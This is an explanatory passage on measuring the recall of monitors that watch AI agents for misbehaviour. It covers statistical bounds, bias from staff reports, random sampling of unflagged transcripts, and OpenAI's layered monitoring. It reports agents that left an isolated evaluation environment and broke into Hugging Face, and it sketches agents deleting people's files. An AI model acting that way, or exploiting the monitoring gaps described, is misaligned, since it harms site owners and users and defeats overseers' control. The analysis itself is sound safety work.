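| Exact lower bound | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 1 − 3/m | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Catching every reported case is strong evidence that a monitor works if there were 300 reports, but weak evidence if there were five. Ten reports about the same incident should count as roughly one, because a monitor that catches one will probably catch the rest.

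Even a large m supports claims only about the kinds of cases that staff report. Suppose 1,000 transcripts show misbehaviour, which is conspicuous in 300 (for example, the agent deleted somebody's files) and subtle in 700. Staff report 30 of the conspicuous cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor flags all 300 conspicuous cases and 70 of the subtle ones, so it catches every reported case, but its true recall is 370/1,000, or 0.37.

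The monitor still flags all 30 reported cases, so observed recall is 1.00 and the lower bound is 0.90. The propensity formula gives the same observed recall. The mean propensity is 30/370 among the cases the monitor flagged and 30/1,000 among all cases, and 0.37 × (30/370)/(30/1,000) = 1.00.

Comparing the two lists to estimate the total number of cases would not reveal the problem. The usual method, which ecologists use to count animals, multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap. Here that gives 370 × 30/30 = 370 cases, the same number the monitor flagged, so the monitor seems to have missed nothing. The method assumes that the monitor is as likely to flag a case that staff overlooked as one they noticed, which is false in this example.

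The additional incidents show that employees miss some of what the monitor finds, but not how many incidents both miss.

### What a random sample would add

Reviewers could look for the cases that both miss by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, as in an elusion test. If they read 3,000 out of 20 million, a kind of misbehaviour that occurs in one unflagged transcript in 500 would appear about six times in the sample, and the chance of missing it would be about 0.2%. This works even if no employee has noticed the behaviour before, provided that reviewers recognise it when they read it.

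A random sample is much less useful for rare behaviour. If the 3,000 transcripts contain no misbehaviour, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. That allows for 20,000 missed cases. Even if all 1,000 alerts were correct, recall could be as low as 1,000/21,000, or about 0.05. To show that the monitor had missed no more than 1,000 cases, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 transcripts and find no misbehaviour.

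Sampling more heavily at higher scores, as described for legal review, would tighten the limit mainly for misses that the monitor scored fairly high.

OpenAI has since added a different kind of random sample. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* describes an expanded system, announced in October 2026, in which simple classifiers screen activity first. A language model, rather than a person, then reviews a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Each case it finds in the sample represents about 20 that the classifiers missed, so four finds would suggest about 80 misses. This estimates the classifiers' recall relative to the language model and leaves out anything both miss. Internal coding traffic goes directly to the language model, so the sample doesn't measure what the model misses there.

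Recall also depends on which activity the monitors cover. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the incident began in internal evaluations where these monitors were not active. If a tenth of all misbehaviour occurs in unmonitored activity, a monitor that catches everything else has an overall recall of 0.90. OpenAI now monitors all internal coding traffic. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation.

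OpenAI also replayed the behaviour recorded in July, and the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. This is a useful check that the system responds to a known failure. As an estimate of recall, it rests on one case (m = 1), which gives a lower bound of 0.05, and OpenAI had strengthened the monitors after seeing that case.
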